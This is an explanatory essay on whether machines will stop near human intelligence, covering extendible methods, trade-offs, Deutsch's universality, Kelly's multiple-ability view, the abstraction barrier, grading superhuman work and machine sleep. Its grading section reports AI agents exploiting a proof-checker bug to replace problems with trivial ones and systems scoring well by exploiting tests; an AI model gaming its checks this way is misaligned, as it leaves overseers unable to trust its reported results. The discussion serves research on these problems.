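The argument depends almost entirely on whether the first human-level machine will come from an extendible method, because the rest follows from the definition of "extendible." Chalmers notes that having children, for example, creates human-level intelligence but is not an extendible method, because improving the way people conceive does not make their children more intelligent.

Copying a brain may have the same drawback. Engineers improve an emulation by making it behave more like the person they scanned, so a perfect emulation would be only as clever as that person. Hanson's ems would stay at that level unless somebody found a way to alter them. Chalmers thinks ems would help to find a way, since fast or numerous ems could do research and scientists could experiment on simulated brains.

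Machine learning looks much more extendible. If engineers train a network to human level, they can try a better learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers made this argument in 2010, when he did not know which method would succeed, and it is stronger now that trained networks lead the field.

Walsh asks why anyone should expect the improvement to come soon. He says that learning algorithms often stop improving at a particular task, however much they are adjusted. He also says that being good at a task is different from being good at learning. For example, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people, not the speech recognition programs, had worked to improve deep learning itself.

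Walsh is right about the difference, but this step in Chalmers's argument requires only that people can improve the method, and they have kept doing so. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a system to match the best image recognition of 2012 has since fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small changes. Reaching an old standard with less computing power is different from reaching a new one, but it lets developers train larger systems with the computing power they have.

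A more serious gap in the argument is that it leaves open how far an "extendible" method can be extended. A method can improve every year and then stop improving. Some researchers suspect an abstraction barrier, meaning that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. If they are right, engineers could extend such training only up to the limits of human concepts.

Chalmers considers the possibility that the human mind is at a local maximum, where better minds exist but every small change to a mind like ours makes it worse. Cegłowski's genius lost in contemplation would be an example of a mind made worse in this way. Chalmers replies that minds can differ in an enormous number of ways, so it is unlikely that every small change would be for the worse. He also thinks designers can leap to a quite different design, which evolution could not do.

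His first reply is weaker than it sounds, because a useful change to a mind may require several others at the same time, in which case the number of single changes matters less. His second reply is more convincing, because trained networks are already so unlike brains that we could infer little about them from a local maximum for brains.

### When a limit is a trade-off

Evolutionary psychologists have a reason to doubt that human mental limits are accidental. If a small change in brain chemistry would improve people's memories, and better memory always helped, natural selection should have spread the change long ago. It has not, so better memory may also have disadvantages.

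Some of the trade-offs that limit human intelligence are physical. A larger brain would need more food, and a wider pelvis would make it safer to give birth to babies with larger heads but would make walking harder. Machines don't face these trade-offs, which supports the view that human limits come from biology. The brain may be an excellent compromise for an animal with 20 watts available for thinking and still be a poor guide to what is possible with a gigawatt.

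Other trade-offs come from the task, and a machine could face those too. Anyone with several problems has to decide how long to stay with one before trying another. Suppose *t* hours on a problem yield 1 − e^(−*t*) units of progress, so that each further hour yields less than the last, and it takes an hour to switch to a fresh problem. Average progress is then (1 − e^(−*t*)) / (*t* + 1) units an hour, which is highest when the worker switches after about 69 minutes. A drug that made people concentrate for longer would help those who give up too early and harm those who already persist long enough. Stimulants seem to work somewhat like this, in that they tend to help people who start with low scores on a task, while those with high scores often gain nothing or get worse.

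However, the best compromise depends on how quickly the worker can switch problems. If switching takes six minutes instead of an hour, the best time to spend on each problem falls to about 25 minutes, and average progress roughly doubles, from 0.32 to 0.66 units an hour. A machine that switched quickly would still have a best level of persistence, but it would get more done at that level than any person could.

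Memory may also involve a trade-off, in which forgetting details makes it easier to see what matters. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who found faces hard to remember, because he noticed how much each face changed from one moment to the next. If every mind had to choose between remembering and generalising, more memory would not make a machine more intelligent. But language models have memorised far more text than any person and can still answer many questions that nobody has written down before, so the trade-off can't be as severe as Shereshevsky's case suggests.

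A trade-off would stop machines at the human level only if it applied to every kind of mind and became severe at about our level, and none of these examples meets both conditions.

### Abilities that come from limits

Some human abilities may exist because of human limits. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that three limits shape human intelligence. People have little time to learn, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

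He traces a different human ability to each limit. People learn from very few examples because early humans who needed thousands to recognise a tiger would not have survived. They break problems into parts because they have little computing capacity. Because they cannot copy their thoughts, they have language, teaching and institutions that preserve knowledge after people die.

The Rubik's cube shows how limited capacity shapes the methods people use. Researchers used a great deal of computation to show that the cube can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but listing the shortest solutions takes a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but they work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and their method fits in a short booklet.

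A machine that lacks these limits might never develop the abilities that go with them. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person speaking at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. A system with so much data has less need to learn from a few examples, so it may do badly in fields where only a few exist. Griffiths mentions cosmology, and software that has to adapt quickly to each new user.

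Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar argument about communication from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People can think much faster than they can speak or listen, and Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces them to build rich models of the world and of one another. A machine that exchanges information quickly may not need such models and so may not acquire them. Genewein and colleagues answer that AI systems trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but that it is unclear whether this is enough.

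Both arguments explain how people came to have these abilities, but leave open whether a machine could get them another way. Griffiths compares evolution to a long period of training that every person inherits, so the human ability to learn quickly also depends on a great deal of earlier experience. Developers can also impose a limit on purpose, for example by rewarding a system for learning a new task from ten examples. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people more where they face the same constraints, and he describes machines without those constraints as having a different but not lesser kind of intelligence.

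His argument does suggest that machines' abilities will be uneven. Machines could far surpass people where data are plentiful and lag behind them elsewhere. That could slow progress in original research, where by definition few examples exist.

### Limits on any mind

Walsh points out that complex systems can have limits which people discover only by observation. For example, primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and this pattern suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might similarly have a limit that emerges from its complexity. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that people are close to such a limit, and little reason to suppose that it is far above them. Even so, in 2016 he expected machines to exceed human intelligence within thirty or forty years, though he doubts that they would then improve at a runaway pace.

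Physics allows far more computation than emulating a human brain is estimated to require. Sotala cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most 10⁴⁰ operations a second, a thousand trillion times the highest of the estimates for emulating a brain. But a mind might stop benefiting from extra computation long before it reached that limit.

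Logic also sets limits. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. This limit would apply to a superintelligence, but it also applies to people, so it gives no reason to expect machines to stop at our level.

Computational complexity theory gives a stronger reason to doubt that faster machines will achieve great things. For some problems, every known method that always finds the best answer takes twice as long each time the problem grows by one item. A machine a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A machine a million times faster can handle about twenty more. Walsh, like Genewein and colleagues, points out that such results usually describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well in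 practice. Walsh adds that even approximate methods have limits, so a superhuman machine would also be unable to solve some problems.

Limited knowledge has a similar effect. A forecaster can measure the weather with only limited precision, and small errors grow until the forecast is useless. A more intelligent forecaster with the same instruments could probably forecast further ahead, but perhaps only by a few days.

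The gap between people and the best possible performance therefore varies from task to task. It is zero in noughts and crosses, which any careful adult can play perfectly, and about 30 moves on the Rubik's cube. Nobody knows how large it is in science or politics, where it matters most.

Machines could also level off well below any such limit if each improvement made the next one harder to find. Chalmers regards this as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He imagines a first generation of machines 10% more intelligent than its makers, a second that adds 5%, a third that adds 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%, so the machines would pass the human level but stay close to it.

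## The view that machines will level off near humans for other reasons

If gains shrink as Chalmers describes, machines would level off at about a fifth more intelligent than their makers, even if they never got tired or bored. Other arguments for levelling off near humans also don't depend on a weakness in the machine. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can already understand anything that any mind can. Kelly denies that a machine could be generally smarter than people, because he thinks there is no general scale of intelligence. Some researchers suspect that machines trained on human work cannot get beyond human ideas, or that people cannot build and grade something more able than themselves.

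### People as universal explainers

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, writes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can". He starts from a basic result in computer science, that a computer with the right elementary operations can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A phone, for example, could run a supercomputer's program very slowly. Deutsch holds that brains are universal in this sense and that all thinking is computation. People and machines can therefore have the same thoughts, apart from limits of speed and memory, and he expects technology to remove those differences.

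People might still lack concepts that another mind has. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage that opens the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch argues in reply that if people lack only speed or memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something else, part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural.

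But there may still be explanations that people can't grasp and another mind can. To rule this out, Deutsch must also assume that the ability to explain comes all at once, so that a mind that can create explanations at all can eventually create any explanation. He calls this a jump to universality and presents it as a guess. One participant in the discussion adds that people could not discover an exception by introspection, because they could not think of an explanation that was beyond them.

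In his podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked how this fits with the differences between people. He said more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such people differ from physicists in what they have learned and want to learn, not in their hardware. He also thinks an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody could rewire its neurons to hold the program of a human mind.

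We can infer little about performance from universality, as the example of the ape shows. By Deutsch's standard an ape's brain could do physics, but no ape has ever done any. Deutsch would say that apes lack the program for creating explanations, that people have it, and that no better kind of program exists. But two programs that can do exactly the same things may differ enormously in efficiency. To sort a million names, a simple program that compares every name with every other needs about half a trillion comparisons, while a good one needs about 20 million. If a machine found explanations more efficiently by the same factor of 25,000, Deutsch could call it merely faster than a person, but in one year it would do as much thinking as a person could do in 25,000.

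Speed and memory would also matter a great deal in ordinary research. Suppose a field has produced 100,000 papers of 5,000 words each. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly seventeen years to read them, and would have forgotten most of the early ones by the end. A machine that reads a 100,000-word book every second would finish in under an hour and a half and could return to any page. A discovery might depend on noticing that two of the papers contradict each other, and there are about five billion pairs to consider. A person would have almost no chance of making that discovery, but might well understand it once the machine explained it.

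Deutsch expects people to keep up by using the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory. Existing tools give his doubt some support, since a computer does a person's calculations faster without making the person understand the results any faster. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect faster computers to help people somewhat and AI systems much more.

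Even if brain upgrades arrive, upgraded people would also be far above the present human level. A participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book grants that he might come to understand anything with enough added hardware, but says he could not then explain it to his present self, just as he could not have explained semiconductor physics to his kindergarten self. Deutsch argues that people need not be left behind forever, which is compatible with machines going far beyond what anyone can do today.

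### No single scale

Kelly thinks universality misleads people because it ignores time. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium, he points out that two computers that can run the same programs are not equivalent if one takes too long to be useful. He expects silicon minds to think quite differently from ours. But he does not expect them to be above us, because he thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities that do not add up to one quantity.

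Kelly's evidence comes mostly from animals. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He writes that machines will exceed people in many respects, but that no single machine will do everything better. He compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, though no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

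Kelly is right that a ranking often depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose a person scores 50 on each of three tests, in mathematics, memory and social judgement, while a machine scores 90, 90 and 20. With equal weights, the machine leads 67 to 50. If social judgement gets 70% of the weight and the others 15% each, the person leads 50 to 41. The Legg-Hutter score settles such cases by giving more weight to simpler tasks, but an employer hiring a nurse has no reason to accept those weights.

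If the machine's social judgement improves to 60, however, it is ahead under any weighting. "Smarter than humans" then has a clear meaning without a single scale. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in a similar way, requiring better performance than humans on virtually all tasks. Kelly's objection therefore affects claims about machines that are better than people at some things and worse at others, as all machines so far have been.

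He expects this mixture to last because engineers always face trade-offs, and a machine that does everything cannot match specialised machines at each task. But people are generalists too, so a general machine could surpass them while losing to a specialised machine in every field, especially if it can use a gigawatt of power. Engineers could also combine many specialised systems with a program that sends each task to the best one. This would work less well for jobs that need several abilities at once, such as nursing, where a change in a patient's mood may be the first sign of an infection.

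If machines passed people on one task after another, there would be no particular day when a smarter machine arrived, but the human level would stop mattering for each task in turn. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still require people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Kelly's view would still be a fair description of how uneven the change was, and a reason to distrust any single measure of it, but not a reason to think anyone's job was safe.

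Kelly also argues that intelligence must be finite, because every other physical quantity is, and asks why people could not already be at the maximum. People may be close to the best possible score on a few tasks. But if intelligence has hundreds of separate dimensions, as he believes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all their limits to fall at the human level. His own example of squirrels, which remember where they buried thousands of acorns, shows that at least one limit is higher.

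### The abstraction barrier

Machines that learn from human writing might reach the human level and stay there because they have nobody better to learn from. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a hypothesis called the abstraction barrier that gives one possible reason. Current models learn concepts such as force and causality from text by people who had already formed them. If the hypothesis is correct, models can recombine these concepts but cannot add to them, and any superhuman ability they have comes only from speed and memory. They would resemble the people with faster hardware that Deutsch imagines, except that they would lack the ability to create explanations, which he thinks every true AGI would have.

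Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on the usual quantity of text, but all the science in it predates Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the model, but a scholar who had read everything in print in 1650 would not have reached general relativity either. That took more than 250 years, during which people built better telescopes, measured the speed of light and found that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The imaginary model has only text to work from. A fairer test would set a smaller step, such as inventing calculus, and let the model make observations, run experiments and build on its own results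 for as long as it needed. Nobody can run the experiment exactly as described, because far too little text survives from before Newton.

Other researchers have similar doubts about large steps. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites an argument by Zahavy that language models struggle with the kind of leap that led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. It explains that such leaps matter because a new basic concept not only summarises what people already know but also lets them think things they could not think before.

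Lerchner himself argues for the barrier on more philosophical grounds: a computer's physical states count as symbols only because somebody has decided which physical differences matter, and only a being with experiences can make such decisions. He concludes that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), his main target is the claim that AI systems could be conscious. Even if he is right about consciousness, a limit on ability follows only with the extra premise that only conscious beings can form useful concepts. If a machine sorts its instrument readings in a way nobody has tried, and this makes its predictions more accurate, then for scientific purposes it has a new concept, whether or not it experiences anything.

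### Doing better than the teacher

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that learning to predict human text does not by itself limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, anybody with a calculator can multiply two primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. A model that has seen only the product must factorise it to predict the rest, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are large. Yudkowsky did not expect models to manage this, and his argument leaves open how far training actually gets.

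A chess experiment then showed that a model could surpass everyone it had learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models on games by players rated below a fixed limit. Models trained with a limit of 1000 or 1300 played above that limit, provided they almost always chose the move they assigned the highest probability. The model trained with a limit of 1500 did not play above 1500.

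The improvement works like a vote. Suppose a hundred weak players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad ones. The best move gets about 40 votes and each bad move about ten, so a model that always plays the most popular move will play the best one. But if most players make the same mistake, the model will make it too. Imitation of this kind can remove individual errors but not shared ones, so it is unlikely to take a model far beyond the best human players.

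DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned without any human games. It started with only the rules and a network that played almost at random. Before each move, a search used the network's estimates to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen without searching. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which gave the next search better estimates. By repeating these steps, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

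AlphaZero also seems to have formed concepts that people did not have. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues found superhuman chess concepts in the system and developed a way to teach them to grandmasters. This is strong evidence that computation can produce new abstractions without experience. A defender of the barrier could still say that people gave AlphaZero the board, the pieces and the rules, so it never had to work out what the important objects were, which is a large part of the work in physics.

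Developers now also use reinforcement learning on language models, especially for mathematics and programming. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a program can often check the outcome of such tasks, so training does not have to rely on people's opinions of the answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only brings out what the model had already learned from text.

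*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original "base" models solved more with many attempts. In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, a base model might have a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 and no chance of solving the rest. After training, it might have a 90% chance on each of 60 and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model would solve one or two on average, and the trained model would solve 54. With 256 attempts, the base model would solve nearly all of its 80, while the trained model would still solve only 60.

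The study concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the base model and could not go beyond it. Later work partly supports this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already check their work and abandon a failed approach, and that training mostly teaches them when to do so. In one experiment on the model Qwen3, starting the answer with a word such as "Alright" produced much of the improvement that reinforcement learning gives. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite for training that presents tasks in a planned order, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes the question as open.

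A base model gives some probability to almost any text, so it could nearly always write the correct solution. If training raises the chance of that from one in a billion to one in two, the model has a new ability as far as its users are concerned. The 2025 result is more troubling because the trained models seemed to lose solutions that the base models could find in a practical number of attempts. That loss would matter less if developers could keep adding abilities in other ways.

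The same study found one such way, called distillation, in which a model can learn new patterns of reasoning from a stronger model's answers. The strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, but it can produce better answers when it has more time to think, and developers can train the next model on those. Genewein and colleagues compare this to the way AlphaZero's network learned from its own search. They also cite evidence that models get worse when developers repeatedly train them on their own unimproved output, so the extra thinking has to improve the answers.

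By 2026 language models were producing mathematics that was not in any text. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, which had been open for 60 years. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians checked it. Genewein and colleagues list more recent work, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

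These proofs may combine known ideas in ways that nobody had tried, without introducing a new concept, which would be compatible with the abstraction barrier. But then the barrier would still allow machines to find results that had eluded mathematicians for decades, so it is a poor reason to expect machines to stop at the human level in mathematics. The evidence about abstraction is also mixed. In a test reported in Nautilus, Hector Zenil and colleagues asked leading models to find the pattern behind short sequences and continue them, and some newer models did worse than older ones.

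### Grading work that people cannot do

Machines might level off near human intelligence because their builders are human. If researchers have trouble designing anything more able than themselves, progress will slow near their own level, and a more intelligent species would have the same trouble at a higher level. This would explain why machines might stop close to us even if intelligence itself has no limit there.

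The claim that people cannot design a machine more capable than themselves has already proved false in narrow fields. AlphaZero's developers could not have beaten it at Go, and they did not need to know which moves were good because they designed a procedure for learning them. This worked only because the rules of Go determine who has won. AlphaZero also trained by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did and the game stayed difficult. In most kinds of work, somebody has to judge the results, and people may be unable to judge work that is much better than their own.

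Suppose a grader sees two answers and picks the better one with probability *q*. The number of comparisons needed to tell a real difference from chance is roughly proportional to 1 / (2*q* − 1)². If *q* falls from 90% to 51%, training needs about 1,600 times as many comparisons to learn the same thing. At 50%, no number of comparisons is enough. Below 50%, which can happen if wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones, training makes the model worse.

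Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. General ability is especially hard to grade because a model can do very well on a set of separate tests without being generally intelligent. People already struggle to write new tests as fast as models master the old ones. Designers build automatic graders for the behaviour they expect, so a system under strong pressure to score well may find unexpected behaviour that scores highly for the wrong reasons. If nobody solves the problem, Genewein and colleagues expect progress to stall or systems to become good mainly at exploiting their tests.

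This limit applies less in fields with reliable checks, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes some work to discover that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but anybody can confirm it in a minute. In a formal proof language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes out every step of a proof, and a small program confirms that each one follows from the rules. The program needs no mathematical insight, so it can check a proof that no living person could have found. Developers can therefore keep rewarding a model for correct proofs even when its ability is well past the human level.

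Even then, people have to build the checker properly. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which Paglieri and colleagues had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers thought the objectors could have contained it if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters.

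A proof checker also cannot tell whether a theorem is worth proving or whether a new definition will be useful, which mathematicians learn over years by working with it. Deutsch argues more generally that nobody can specify in advance what a good new explanation will look like, and that developers will therefore never create an AGI by training a program to meet a testable objective. The successes in mathematics count against his argument only in part, because each problem came with a clear statement of what would solve it.

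People can sometimes recognise a good explanation that they could not have produced. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to the physicist David Deutsch in September 2025 that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years. Physicists have tried and failed for a century to reconcile quantum theory with general relativity, as a solution would require. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch would accept a model's solution as convincing evidence of general intelligence if the model could also explain how and why it had found it. Physicists could judge such a theory even if they could not have invented it, although they might need years of experiments.

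Slow grading would delay progress without stopping it at any particular level. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to write new tests, making systems compete, and breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check with a machine's help. None of these yet provides a safe and general measure of superhuman ability.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the abstraction barrier could hold any single system at about the human level, but they think a large collective might still get well past that level. Yet their standard for superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of human experts over ten years, and those experts can form new concepts. If no copy of a system can form one, a million copies could match the experts only on problems that existing concepts are enough to solve, unless the group can form concepts that none of its members could. Existing concepts may be enough for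 most engineering and much of mathematics. For the rest, Genewein and colleagues think AI may have to form concepts directly from raw observations and test them against the physical world, where it would have to wait for experiments just as people do.

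## Whether a mind that keeps learning needs sleep

If machines have to form new concepts from their own observations and experiments, they will have to keep learning while they work. Animals do this too. According to *Mechanisms of Activation of Brain’s Drainage during Sleep*, a 2023 review, every animal with a nervous system sleeps, and people spend about a third of their lives asleep. If learning requires sleep, a machine that learned as people do might also have to stop for a third of the day.

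A sleeping animal can't watch for predators, so most researchers assume that sleep brings some essential benefit, as Miao, Luo and colleagues note in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia* (2024). Researchers disagree about what the benefit is. Some proposals concern the upkeep of brain tissue, and others concern how the brain processes information. A computer has no tissue, so only the second kind could apply to it. Brain emulations may be an exception, since a faithful copy could keep the urge to sleep even if sleep did it no good.

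### Clearing waste from the brain

The brain relies on the fluid that circulates around and through it to carry away waste proteins, which lymph vessels do in most of the body. McKinley, McCarthy and Lynch explain this in *Don't Lose Sleep Over Neurodegeneration* (2013), a commentary on an influential experiment by Xie and colleagues. Xie's team put fluorescent dye into this fluid in mice and found that the dye went deeper into the cortex when the animals were asleep or anaesthetised. They concluded that sleep helps the fluid wash out waste such as amyloid beta, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. One possible reason, described in the 2025 review *Astrocytes at the heart of sleep*, is that the space between cells in the cortex grows by about 60% during sleep.

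Miao and colleagues think the experiment could equally well show the opposite. The amount of dye in a region depends on how fast the dye leaves as well as how fast it arrives, so a build-up might mean that the brain is draining more slowly. They injected a small-molecule dye directly into the brain tissue of male mice and compared how much reached the frontal cortex with how much would have arrived if none had left the brain. In mice without anaesthetic, the brain had cleared 70–80% of the dye by the time its concentration peaked, after two or three hours. Clearance was significantly lower in sleeping mice than in waking ones, and was also lower under each of three anaesthetics.

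This has not settled the question. Amyloid beta is about eight times as heavy as the dye, and Miao and colleagues accept that larger molecules may behave differently. *From run-to-failure to condition-based care* (2026) describes newer evidence for the older view. In a 2025 study, Hauglund and colleagues found that slow pulsing of the blood vessels pumps fluid through the brain during sleep. But *Sleep Patterns and Human Brain Health*, a 2025 review, finds no consistent evidence that sleep clears waste from the human brain. It suggests that the brain may instead produce less waste at night, because neurons are less active. In an early scanning study, the brain used 43.8% less glucose in deep sleep than when awake.

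The outcome hardly matters for machines. A computer's main waste is heat, which its cooling system removes while the computer works. Even an emulated brain would accumulate waste proteins only if its builders chose to simulate them.

### Turning down the connections

*Time to Be SHY?* (Tononi and Cirelli, 2012) proposes that the brain needs sleep because it changes as it learns. On this hypothesis, learning during the day strengthens synapses, the connections between neurons, more than it weakens them, and sleep weakens them again throughout the brain. According to *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep*, a 2017 review, the stronger synapses would use more energy, leave less room for further learning and make it harder for neurons to distinguish signals from noise.

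Suppose a synapse can have a strength of at most 10, and two synapses have reached 6 and 9. If another day of learning adds 3 to each, they end at 9 and 10, and the difference between them shrinks from 3 to 1. If sleep first halves them to 3 and 4.5, the same day of learning takes them to 6 and 7.5, which leaves a difference of 1.5. The brain keeps more of what it had learned and still has room to learn more.

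The hypothesis remains disputed. Frank (2012), in *Erasing Synapses in Sleep*, grants that experiments on fruit flies give it important support but calls the underlying mechanisms mysterious. *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states* (2021) cites proposals that sleep strengthens, stabilises or prunes synapses.

If Tononi and Cirelli are right, an artificial network could have a similar problem, because its connections are numbers (called weights) that training can push too high. A common remedy, weight decay, shrinks each weight by a tiny fraction at every step of training. A machine might therefore need to weaken its connections, but it could do so while learning rather than in a separate phase.

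### How new learning erases old

Memory provides a better argument for machine sleep. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a standard account of how people form lasting memories. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records the day's events in detail, while the cortex slowly learns general patterns. During deep sleep the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, which gradually combines them with what it has already learned. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained in 1995 why a brain might need both systems. A network that learns new material quickly can lose what it learned before, which AI researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

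A network with four weights is enough to show this. The network has to tell picture A from picture B. Each picture lights up three pixels, two of them shared. The network adds up the weights of the lit pixels, and the total should be 1 for A and −1 for B. All the weights start at zero, and training changes the weights of the lit pixels by equal amounts until the total is right.

Training on A sets its three weights to 1/3 each. Picture B then scores 2/3 because it shares two pixels with A, so training on B has to lower its three weights by 5/9 each to bring the score to −1. This leaves the shared weights at −2/9. A now scores 1/3 − 4/9, or −1/9, and the network misclassifies it as B. The network has enough weights to get both pictures right, and it does if training alternates between them. The shared weights then settle at 0, the weight for A's own pixel at 1 and the weight for B's own pixel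 at −1.

Training that mixes old and new material is called interleaving. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* (2022) notes that researchers originally saw it as an approximation of what the brain may do during sleep. Interleaving requires keeping the old material. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* (2020) lists two alternatives, freezing the connections that matter most to old skills or having a model recreate the old material. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* (2022) suggests that the brain also recreates material, by replaying typical examples of a category, since it could hardly store every experience. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020) reports that practice on recreated examples can prevent catastrophic forgetting in artificial networks, at least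 on toy problems.

### Networks with a sleep phase

In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) tried something closer to biological sleep. After each new task, they cut the network off from real images and fed it noise. Each pixel flickered on and off at a rate that depended on its average brightness in earlier training images. The connection between two neurons grew stronger if they fired one after the other, and weaker if the receiving neuron fired while the sending one was silent. The researchers did not have to store old images, because traces of them remained in the weights. Neurons that had responded to particular digits in training fired more often during this noise than neurons picked at random.

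A small network learned four simple images of 100 pixels each, two at a time. When the images overlapped by more than about 12 pixels, learning the second pair erased the first. With an overlap of 14 pixels, a sleep phase fully restored the first pair by making the pixels found only in that pair suppress the neurons for the second.

Tadros and colleagues ran harder tests on three standard image collections, each with ten classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. The network learned two classes at a time and slept after each pair. The researchers then measured how many images it classified correctly across all ten classes.

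| Training method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair after another, no sleep | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Sleep after each pair | 48% | 42% | 45% |
| Only changes that spare old tasks | 77% | 58% | 34% |
| Rehearsal with 0.75% of the old images | 80% | 55% | 39% |
| The same rehearsal plus sleep | 86% | 68% | 58% |
| All ten classes at once | 98% | 88% | 72% |

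Without sleep, the scores were close to the roughly 20% that a network would get by recognising only the last two of ten classes, so the network had lost almost everything it learned from the earlier pairs. Sleep more than doubled the scores, but they remained well below those of a network that learned all the classes together.

Sleep also weakened newer learning. In a test on photographs of birds, which the network learned in two halves, sleep raised accuracy on the first half from 5% to 63% but lowered accuracy on the second from 95% to 45%. The average rose only from about 50% to 54%, so in that test sleep mostly evened out accuracy between the two halves.

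The results don't show that a learning machine has to sleep. The method that allows only changes that spare old tasks needs no offline phase, and it beat sleep on digits and clothing. Tadros and colleagues describe its overall advantage as slight, but on digits it was 29 percentage points. Rehearsal with fewer than 1% of the old images also beat sleep on those two collections. Sleep was most useful when added to rehearsal, and it helped most on the colour photographs. These results come from small networks, most with only two hidden layers, so they are weak evidence of how well the same methods would work in a large language model.

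### Language models that "sleep" and "dream"

Most language models don't need sleep, because they stop learning when their training ends. Conversations don't change such a model's weights, so they can't make a connection too strong or replace an old skill with a new one. The model also remembers none of those conversations. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A model can use new information only while that information is in its context, the text it can read at one time.

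Developers have nevertheless begun to describe some of what these models do as sleep. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models study material before anybody asked about it. One of their test problems describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. Before any question arrives, a model could work out that Bob can always win if the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. If somebody then asks how many pile sizes up to 2,024 let Bob win, the model only has to count them.

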